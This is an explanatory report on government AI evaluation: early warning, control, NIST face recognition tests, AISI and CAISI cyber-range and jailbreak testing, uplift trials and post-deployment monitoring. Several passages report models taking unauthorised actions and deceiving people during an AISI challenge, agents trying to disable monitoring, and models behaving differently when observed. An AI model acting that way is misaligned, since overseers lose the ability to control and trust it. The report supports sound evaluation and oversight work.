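# AI Evaluation as Governance Infrastructure: Early Warning, Control and the Balance Between Innovation and Oversight

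## What the proposal is and where it came from

AI evaluation is the structured testing of an AI system to find out what it can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can make it do. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which use a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule so that people can compare systems. In others, specialists spend days or weeks trying to get a single model to show a harmful ability. Developers, the companies and groups that train AI models, have long run tests for their own purposes. In the 2020s, a number of researchers and officials began to argue that governments should treat standardised AI testing as a public service and rely on it much as they rely on economic statistics or drug trials.

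The service would warn governments of dangerous abilities while they still had time to prepare, and would supply the findings on which rules and release decisions depend. Much of the debate concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose models about as capable as the most advanced ones of their time, because new abilities usually appear in them first. It also concerns evaluation bodies, which are public or private organisations that test AI systems they did not build.

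### Why governments learn late

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy at Aston University in Britain, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can change its course cheaply, but nobody can yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

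*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) bases its proposal on the fact that the people selling a new AI system usually know the most about it. At the time, Jess Whittlestone worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and Jack Clark at the developer Anthropic. They listed technologies that governments had been unprepared for: face recognition sold by private firms such as Clearview AI, deepfake video, biased vision and language systems, and recommendation algorithms that pushed some users towards extremism. Officials had no regular way of measuring any of these when companies put them on the market. Whittlestone and Clark thought the usual remedy, calling in a panel of experts, was too slow and too infrequent.

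They thought the surprises were avoidable, because the technologies had spent more than a decade in research, much of it published openly, and shared benchmarks had recorded the progress. They thought governments, which already track inflation, road traffic and infections, could track AI progress too.

### The 2021 proposal

Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement, which means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which means repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. For example, a single measurement in 2018 by the academic project Gender Shades found that commercial face-analysis systems from IBM, Microsoft and others performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its systems in response. A government that monitored these systems by running the same check on every new release would know whether the improvement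 lasted. It could also compare trends. If AI tools for attacking computer systems were improving much faster than tools for defending them, officials could move money into defence.

The proposal covered systems already in use and the research that would produce the next ones. Governments would test systems in use for bias, robustness and possible misuse. Where no good test existed, they would pay for one, such as a collection of recorded regional accents for checking speech recognition. To track research, they would count publications, follow benchmark scores and monitor the resources used, above all computing power, data and money. Resources can give an earlier signal than scores. Language models tend to become more capable when trained with more computing power, so an official who knows where the large training runs are has a fair idea of who will soon have a highly capable model.

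Whittlestone and Clark named six uses for the information:

- checking whether systems on the market conform to regulation, including after updates;
- ranking systems by traits such as fairness or energy use, so that buyers can choose and companies compete;
- giving impact assessments a common method;
- comparing the strength of different countries in AI;
- steering research money;
- early warning of risks and opportunities.

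Early warning came last, and most of their examples were everyday. They hoped better information would let governments step in sooner and with a lighter touch than regulation.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure (the pooled datasets, search tools and indexes) in public hands, although universities and companies could do part of the work. Officials who build a measuring system can fit it to the decisions they face, gain skills that other departments can borrow, and depend less on outsiders when the questions change. Whittlestone and Clark also feared that if industry wrote the assessment methods, companies would in effect be "marking their own work". Another worry was that a government could fund a measurement body whose findings never reached decision-makers. To avoid this, they proposed starting with small pilot projects, each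 tied to a policy need and to officials who had asked for the result.

The proposal limited governments to studying commercially available systems, with no more access to a company's internal information than an ordinary customer would have. That limit now looks surprising. Whittlestone and Clark made some room for confidential exchanges about security threats, but they did not ask for access to unreleased models. A government would therefore first see a new model when everyone else did, including criminals, and any earlier warning would have to come from trends. Evaluation bodies today test some models before release, which is much more intrusive and depends on the developer granting access.

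Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments built no measurement systems of their own, companies would deploy harmful systems that the state had no tools to address. The information gap between governments and companies would widen until an unpleasant surprise led to rushed, badly informed laws. Private funders would also pay for measurement schemes that served commercial interests.

### From measurement to release decisions

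Two years later both of them joined a larger group that developed the idea further in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper dealt with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Several of the group worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the tests would cover. They called for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as skill in cyberattack, deception or weapons design, and of alignment, meaning whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that its own aims went wrong. A developer would then need very strong protection against both misuse and harmful aims before releasing the model.

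The proposal was new in linking evaluation results to decisions through risk assessments, which would "inform (or bind)" choices about training, release and security. Before a large training run, a developer would test smaller or earlier models for warning signs. If the results were bad enough, it would delay the run, change the method or train a weaker model. After training, it would widen access in stages as evidence of safety accumulated, and it would keep testing after release because users find abilities that testers miss. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that in a mature system a risky training run could need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator. They advised policymakers to mandate external audits of highly capable models and to write these evaluations into the regulation of deployment.

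Such testing had already begun on a small scale. ARC Evals, a research group that later became the independent evaluator METR, had tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread and sustain themselves without human help before their wider release. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged the limits of such testing. Some abilities appear only in larger models, which makes forecasts from small ones less reliable and weakens the 2021 view that progress is broadly predictable. Nobody can list every route to disaster in advance. A clean result may also create false confidence and contribute to the release of a risky model.

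Governments have since built part of what both papers described. In September 2023, *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) listed only six outside organisations known to evaluate such risks and proposed an international consortium to coordinate the work. Britain and the United States set up public evaluation bodies instead. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American body is part of the standards agency NIST and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025; since autumn 2026 its acronym has been CAISSI.

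Nobody can check the 2021 predictions cleanly because governments did build something, but two of them have held up fairly well. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) found in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that decision-makers often still lack the information to tell when they should intervene, or whether an intervention would work. On private measurement, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the companies selling AI are also key players in designing and promoting its evaluations, which serve as both advertising and evidence for or against regulation. More fundamentally, they object that policymakers treat evaluations as if they were technical standards. A standard gets its authority from a process in which recognised experts reach consensus, and most AI evaluations have not gone through such a process.

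Outside testers do not automatically solve this. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret their results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. This standard is hard to meet when researchers use credits from developers and cloud companies.

### What makes it infrastructure

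Evaluation infrastructure differs from the many studies that measure AI systems in that many users share it, it is in place before anyone knows the next question, and people can reuse it for purposes its builders never planned. Markets also tend to underfund it because its findings are a public good. One reader's use of a published test result doesn't make it less useful to others, and the producer cannot easily charge everyone who uses it.

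Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the funding argument in formal terms. Let B be the validity of a test, roughly how well its scores reflect real quality. Let I be the investment in keeping it valid, V(B) the value of that validity to everyone who relies on the scores, and C(I) the cost. A planner acting for society would choose I to maximise V(B) − C(I), and would go on investing until

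V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I),

the point at which a little more investment costs as much as it gives back. A private producer collects only a share α of the value, with α between 0 and 1. It maximises αV(B) − C(I) and stops where

αV′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I),

which comes sooner. Suppose a fresh set of test questions costs $4 million to write and is worth $10 million to all the regulators, buyers and researchers who would use the results. A company able to collect 30 per cent of that value would earn $3 million, so it leaves the questions unwritten.

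The proof depends on α being below 1, which is easy to accept because published scores help people who never pay for them. It does not show that a legislature will make up the shortfall. Politicians may undervalue tests too, particularly tests for disasters that have not happened. Tests also need repeated funding, because a question that every model can answer no longer tells models apart, and Esposito and Zhang argue that harder replacements need scarce and expensive experts.

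### The face recognition precedent

The clearest working example is the independent testing of face recognition software by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. This work goes back to tests in the 1990s. NIST used to hold a round every few years, but in January 2017 it made the test continuous, as SecureIDNews reported in *NIST launches ongoing face recognition test to evaluate accuracy* (2017). This was a change from measurement to monitoring in the sense of the 2021 proposal.

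Developers hand over their software and NIST runs it. The instructions for NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, one branch of the programme, require a developer to sign an agreement, fit its software to an interface that NIST publishes, run it through a validation package, encrypt it and send it in. Participation is free and open to developers worldwide. In the main tests, a participant may send one submission every four months, which limits how far anyone can tune a product by trial and error.

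The data are the valuable part of NIST's face recognition tests. In the 2006 round, NIST used photographs that no developer had seen and tested everyone with the same dataset and method. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports that by 2018 the main collection in one test held 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. That year 0.2 per cent of searches failed, which the trade magazine Machine Design reported as a twentyfold improvement since 2014.

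Once the apparatus existed, NIST could quickly use it to study new questions. In 2019 it compared accuracy across demographic groups for nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers, and found wide differences in most of them. In 2020 the pandemic led NIST to test algorithms on masked faces, and its *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* page soon listed results for 152 algorithms. NIST has since extended the service to detecting photographs that blend two faces, and its *FATE MORPH* page lists a new result as recently as January 2026. Gender Shades, an outside study, built on an earlier NIST dataset and method. By March 2026, according to the trade outlet Biometric Update, developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the one-to-one test, which checks whether two photographs show the same person.

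Face recognition testing is only partly analogous to testing frontier models. A face match has a right answer, and companies can send their software to a laboratory. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, with no answer key for most of them, and its developer normally keeps it on its own computers and decides what testers may see. NIST's example shows that a government can run a trusted, standing test for decades, but not whether one can do so for a technology whose most important abilities are hard to name in advance.

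### Warning and control

The early-warning function means using evaluations to alert decision-makers to a risk while there is time to act. Suppose an evaluation body tests each new model on the same tasks of breaking into practice computer networks, and the success rate rises from almost zero to half within a year. The body tells the national cybersecurity agency, which presses hospitals and power companies to fix old software, without anyone restricting a model or accusing a developer of anything.

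The control function is the use of evaluation results to trigger, condition or lift an obligation or restriction. In 2022, for example, Virginia lifted a year-old ban on most police use of face recognition, as the Associated Press reported in *Virginia lifts ban on police facial recognition technology* (2022), and set conditions on its use. Virginia was the first state to require a NIST evaluation for police systems, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). Under the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, the state's purchasing division could approve only software that NIST had tested. The algorithm had to score at least 98 per cent true positives on a relevant dataset and show "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender. Vendors had to submit new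 evidence every year. This version of the statute was in effect until 1 July 2026.

Even here, test scores left officials with choices to make. In its *DPS Directive* (2025), the Virginia Department of General Services had to decide how many datasets were enough, and chose five from NIST's one-to-one tests or three from its one-to-many tests, which search for a face in a large collection. It published a list of approved algorithms, told police to confirm that they were using the exact version listed, and let agencies submit written requests for review of unlisted software. It set no numerical limit for "minimal" variation between groups. It also let an algorithm qualify on one-to-one results alone, although finding an unknown suspect means searching one photograph against many. A vendor left off the list could fairly ask the department to explain these choices.

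Early warning and control need different standards of evidence and different degrees of secrecy. A warning is worth giving on weak evidence if the response is easy, since a false alarm leads to a few meetings and some early repairs. A binding decision can keep a product off the market, so it needs stated reasons, a route of appeal and proof that will stand up to a hostile expert. Shevlane and colleagues warned that publishing the results of dangerous-capability tests could spur new weapons programmes or push competitors to rush their own releases, so a good warning may have to stay among a few officials. But a company that faces a restriction will want to see the evidence against it, and a court may require its disclosure.

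The tension also affects testing, because a developer may freely show an unfinished model to a body that only gives advice but hesitate if the result could block the release. Keeping the advisers away from any power to decide would address this, but it leads to the failure that Whittlestone and Clark feared in 2021, a measurement body that nobody with power has to listen to.

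## What evaluation bodies measure and how a test is run

Warnings and binding decisions depend on test results, and evaluation bodies run several kinds of test. They measure what a model can do, what it does unasked, how well its safeguards work, how much it helps the person using it, and what happens after its public release. Safeguards are measures to stop a model from doing harm or helping someone else do it, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Results can differ from one kind of test to another. For example, a model may answer questions about viruses better than a trained biologist but give a beginner little help in a laboratory.

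### Dangerous capabilities

Testers concentrate on three dangerous capabilities: breaking into computer systems, helping someone make a biological weapon, and completing long tasks without human help.

Many of the biology tests are written. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, drafting laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. These tests measure the quality of a model's advice. Testing whether anyone could act on that advice requires participants, equipment and months of work.

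Evaluators often express a model's ability to work autonomously as a time horizon. They find out how long each task in a set takes a skilled person, run the model on the same tasks, and work out the task length at which it succeeds with a chosen probability. The horizon is measured in human working time, and the model may take more or less time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) for each task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble AISI's own.

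Governments care most about the growth rate. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/d).

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months, which means a little under a threefold rise in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or an almost sixfold rise in a year. METR's figures imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, a broader skill, so two organisations using different tasks reached similar estimates.

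AISI then ran out of tasks hard enough to measure the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model solved all six of the tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. Because the longest task was 12 hours, AISI could tell that the model's horizon was long but not how long. AISI also has limited data on how long the tasks take people. It timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, and it has only a few timings for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

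### A cyber evaluation from start to finish

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, shows the stages of a typical test. The threat was an attacker who already has a way into a company's network and directs a model to take over the rest autonomously.

Next, the testers need tasks that match the threat. AISI had long used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a system and retrieves a hidden piece of text as proof. On expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. But each challenge tests only one skill, while a real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a cyber range, or simulated network for practising attacks, with about 20 machines in four sections. Experts arranged weaknesses in it to create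 a 32-step route from first exploration to full control.

Evaluators connect the model to a scaffold, a program that lets it issue commands, read the results and decide what to do next. AISI allowed each of the strongest models ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Repetition matters because the same model takes a different path each time. The testers counted how many steps the model completed in each attempt.

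Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole route, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps was a good choice for a government that wants warning. If AISI had recorded only complete takeovers, every earlier model would have scored zero, and the success in April would have seemed sudden.

As a human baseline, AISI estimated that an expert would need about 20 hours. This gives officials some idea of how much human labour a score represents, although the figure was estimated rather than timed.

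AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The test range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how it would perform against a well-defended target. The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result showed almost nothing about its skill with industrial machinery. A later version of the model completed both ranges.

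AISI responded by building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. It built the range with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the range's protections, including encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automatic protection on the machines. The model started on a Linux computer without login details. Its goal was to obtain the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password in the research network, and nobody had planted a route to it.

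On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, after an infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

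Help Net Security notes that in this test nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, that AISI had switched off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons, and that the software had no security updates from September 2026 or later. The network also had no cloud services, which is unusual today. A mistake in the router settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The test is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but weak evidence of whether they can get in. AISI plans to run separate tests starting from outside and inside the network.

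According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, and a model solved it the first time anyone used it. The range can still show whether a weaker model has caught up, but AISI needs another one to rank the two strongest models by how often they succeed.

### Elicitation

A test score depends partly on how hard the testers try. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, further training or repeated attempts, and evaluators work at it because an attacker may later try harder. Small changes can matter. When CAISI tested a Chinese model on mathematics problems, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt the developer had recommended. On AISI's cyber ranges, models were still making progress when they reached the limit of 100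 million tokens. The institute called the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the model could raise them.

Safeguards are the largest obstacle to elicitation. The public version of a model refuses many requests for help with an attack, and filters around it block others. Evaluators who test only that version cannot tell whether the model is unable to write an attack or is able but refuses. This matters because safeguards can fail. A user may find wording that gets past them, a thief may copy the model, or the developer may loosen the filters in an update. People planning a country's defences need to know what the model could do in those cases.

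For this reason evaluators ask developers for versions with reduced safeguards. CAISI uses two configurations, as described in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For capability tests it ran Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters switched off, but left in place the refusals that developers had trained into the models. For safeguard tests it used the public versions. The capability scores overstate what an ordinary customer can do with a model today, and may still understate what someone could do after removing the trained refusals as well.

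### Testing safeguards

In the same July 2026 assessment, CAISI tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks and made each one openly malicious, because much legitimate security work would otherwise look the same. It gave the model the requests as written, then tried 30 publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a refusal, and used the one that worked best. Automated graders recorded whether the model complied in full and how much relevant detail it provided, since a jailbroken model may give a useless answer.

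GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But CAISI also gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model tries to turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 never refused, even though it worked on each task for up to 300 turns. Its safeguards apparently respond to the stated purpose, so it helps with an attack described as a technical exercise but refuses when the user states a criminal aim.

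GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded the answers for compliance and detail but did not check whether they were correct, so a confident wrong answer counts as a failed safeguard. This is a fair way to test whether the model will try to help, but it does not show that the help was useful.

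Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make the model work, run it privately and change it, including by removing its trained refusals. CAISI tested the model using only prompts, so it measured the easiest misuse that remains after release, not the most that a determined person could achieve.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers and withdraw the model, but nobody can do this with an open-weight model once copies are in circulation. Defenders therefore want to know how long open-weight models take to gain abilities that closed models already have. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates this lag by matching an open-weight model with a closed one that has comparable scores and counting the months between their releases.

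AISI tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its cyber ranges. On the short tasks, the model performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February, at all four levels of difficulty. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months before it. AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

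The estimate rests mainly on one model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the comparison, trailed by five months on the short tasks. On "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leaders in cyber ability, so it trailed by more than seven months there. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also made no special effort to elicit the open models' abilities, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are.

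Other measurements broadly agree. CAISI, using its own benchmarks, also matched GLM-5.2's cyber ability to Opus 4.6. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a separate estimate for the research group Epoch AI, used the newer GLM-5.3. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it averaged 17 steps on "The Last Ones", against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the route once in ten attempts. Opus 4.6, which is five months older, had averaged 16, so by that comparison Kimi K3's lag falls within AISI's estimate.

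A government can use such a figure as a planning deadline. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, assumed a lag of four to six months and concluded that open models with comparable cyber abilities would probably appear during 2027, Help Net Security reported. He told organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, install security patches within hours, and replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they cannot patch or monitor. If the lag is seven months at most, a hospital group that needs nine months to replace such a system would have to start before an open model arrives and find temporary protection until the replacement is finished. The same deadline can help officials decide which defenders should get early access to the strongest closed models, and when an evaluation body should set aside time to test a new open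 release.

The deadline is reliable only if the next gap resembles the last. GLM-5.2 matched closed models that came out before the large jump of April 2026, and AISI warns that its comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. The figure also covers only cyber ability, and it would be a poor reason for a government to restrict any one open model without results for that model.

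Price adds to the concern because an attacker using a cheaper, somewhat weaker model can afford many more attempts. Based on advertised rates, AISI put the cost of a full run on the range at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### What models do unasked

In a capability test, evaluators instruct the model to do something harmful to see whether it can. A propensity test measures what the model does when nobody has asked for harm, so evaluators can't use the usual elicitation methods. If a prompt pushes the model towards bad behaviour, the result reflects the prompt rather than the model's own tendencies.

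Tests sometimes produce evidence by accident. According to RANE's *AI agents demonstrate unsanctioned deceptive activity* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions during an AISI cybersecurity challenge and tried to deceive real people in organisations. AISI published its account on 4 August 2026. The episode shows that models can behave this way and that a test can create risks for people outside it. It does not show how often the same models would do this in an office, because AISI had set them a hacking task.

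Rates of misbehaviour are hard to measure, even in a test designed for the purpose. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p on each task, and testers see none in n independent tasks. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound on p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives about 3/n. A model that completes 1,000 test tasks without misbehaving could therefore still misbehave in about 3 of every 1,000 tasks. If customers give it a million tasks a day, that could mean 3,000 incidents daily. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both, which may not be true if it recognises the test.

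### Whether AI helps a novice

People can do the most harm with a dangerous model when it lets them do things they could not do before. Researchers call this added ability uplift and measure it by comparing people who have the model with similar people who do not.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to search the internet without access to AI, and 77 to use both the internet and large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety filters were off.

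Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks representing the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless substitute virus. The researchers told them the goals but gave them no protocols, technical help or list of the materials they needed. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, which was completion of the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

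Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, a difference just short of significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 procedural steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, the AI group had a higher completion rate. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model.

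The trial was too small to show that AI does not help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but too few people finished to support a firm conclusion. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with a wide interval that included no effect. The trial makes very large uplift from those models unlikely, but modest uplift remains quite possible.

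The models tested are also out of date. At the start, participants had the Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI models including o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 arrived on the 28th day of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 on the 35th, so the treatment changed while the researchers were measuring it. The last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. By December 2026 every model was more than a year old. People also get better at using AI, and software that plans and carries out laboratory work could make good advice easier to follow. For such reasons, Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case at the frontier.

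A trial with people is therefore most useful as a check on cheaper tests. The trial by Hong and colleagues showed that models with excellent scores on biology questions gave novices far less help than the scores implied. An evaluation body that repeated the trial each year could track how the relation between scores and actual help changes. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need larger pilots or more time in the laboratory, because expert advice and their own pilot testing had made the tasks look easier for novices than they were.

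Cyberattacks may be different because they require no manual skill. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can now write and run attack scripts on demand. People with no technical background may still find it daunting to install, but chatbots can guide them through it. RAND's researchers also saw one model continue another model's work in a system that was already compromised, which saved time and money. They want tests that include active defenders. For Zero Energy, AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

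### After release

Tests before release take place in controlled settings, and the same model can give different answers to the same question. Post-deployment monitoring measures how a system behaves once people use it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (March 2026), sorts this monitoring into six categories. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops that CAISI held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

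| Category | What monitors measure | A difficulty that practitioners or researchers described |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers to check live output against are scarce, late or expensive |
| Operational | Whether the service runs steadily | Logs lie scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and the quality of the output | Operators know little about who the users are or what they intend |
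| Security | Where attackers could exploit or misuse the system | A system may behave differently under observation |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and other rules | Many organisations do not look for breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects downstream, including on human flourishing | Nobody has settled on metrics for benefits to people |

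Rao and colleagues found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary, but also that methods are immature and there is no common vocabulary. Participants complained that no standards exist to monitor against and that it is often unclear what to measure. Each public database of AI incidents applies its own criteria, and one participant thought what gets recorded depends heavily on news coverage. In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark called for continuous measurement of AI systems in use. The NIST report cites them on this need, which remains five years later.

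Some of the reasons are commercial. A developer often does not know how its model is being used unless the company that built a product on it shares that information, and that company may have promised its customers privacy. Firms gain little by reporting their own failures, and monitoring costs money that competitors may choose not to spend. The evidence for all this is mostly testimony. Rao and colleagues coded quotations and passages by theme, which shows what practitioners worry about but not how common or serious each problem is. Human factors came up far more in the workshops than in the published papers, which suggests that researchers are neglecting the subject.

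The weakest part concerns harms that build up slowly. Participants asked how to detect designs that flatter users or encourage them to treat a chatbot as a person, and how to record changes in people's behaviour as they rely on these systems. Incident reports are a poor tool for this because, as Rao and colleagues note, a harm spread over thousands of people may not be visible in any one of them, so nobody has an incident to report. Their own study covers only AI systems and the components around them, and leaves out social indicators and broad economic trends, where such harms would be most likely to appear.

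Researchers can measure parts of the problem. AISI has published large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes data on British citizens who use AI for emotional support or company. But a persuasion experiment measures short-term effects, and a usage survey counts users but doesn't show whether they are better or worse off. To measure loneliness, dependence or loss of skill, researchers would have to follow people for years and compare them with others who had not used AI. It is hard to keep people in the comparison group from using AI. Even in the eight-week biology trial, with AI services blocked on the network, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported sometimes using AI tools for study help.

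## Who runs the tests, and on what terms

Outsiders can test an open-weight model, or the public version of a closed one, without permission. Deeper tests require the developer's consent, because the developer holds the unreleased models, the training records and most of the usage data. Developers attach conditions to that consent, and what a government can learn from a test depends on what the evaluators may see, who pays them and what they may publish. The results are more likely to change something if someone is required to respond to them.

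### Developers' own teams

Much of the testing still happens inside the companies. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports this of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In-house testers have the best access to a model, and can examine it during training and have the training changed when a result looks bad. OpenAI's staff test the company's monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to switch the monitoring off.

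But the company pays these teams, decides what to publish and can overrule them. The teams may also share the company's blind spots. In November 2026 Anthropic warned in a paper that common safety tests, which send a model a single prompt and count refusals, may not show how the model behaves as a conversation develops.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results. A rival has the skill to test a model well and a motive to look hard for problems. However, the exercise covered only models already on the market, and neither company seems likely to open an unreleased model to its main competitor.

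### Government institutes

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships with developers to fit the commerce secretary's directives. The agreements let it test models before and after release. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but it did not say how many were full assessments and how many were brief checks.

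According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI has about $15 million in 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

CAISI also has no authority, since nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to it. According to Transformer, its tests seem to have had little influence on the release restrictions of June 2026. Politicians have also interfered with its work. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the new testing agreements without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

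The June halt was either short or partial, because in July CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2 and, with AISI, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, both Chinese models. If the halt still covers American models, the public is getting the government's findings only on foreign products, and other countries could reasonably read those reports as trade policy.

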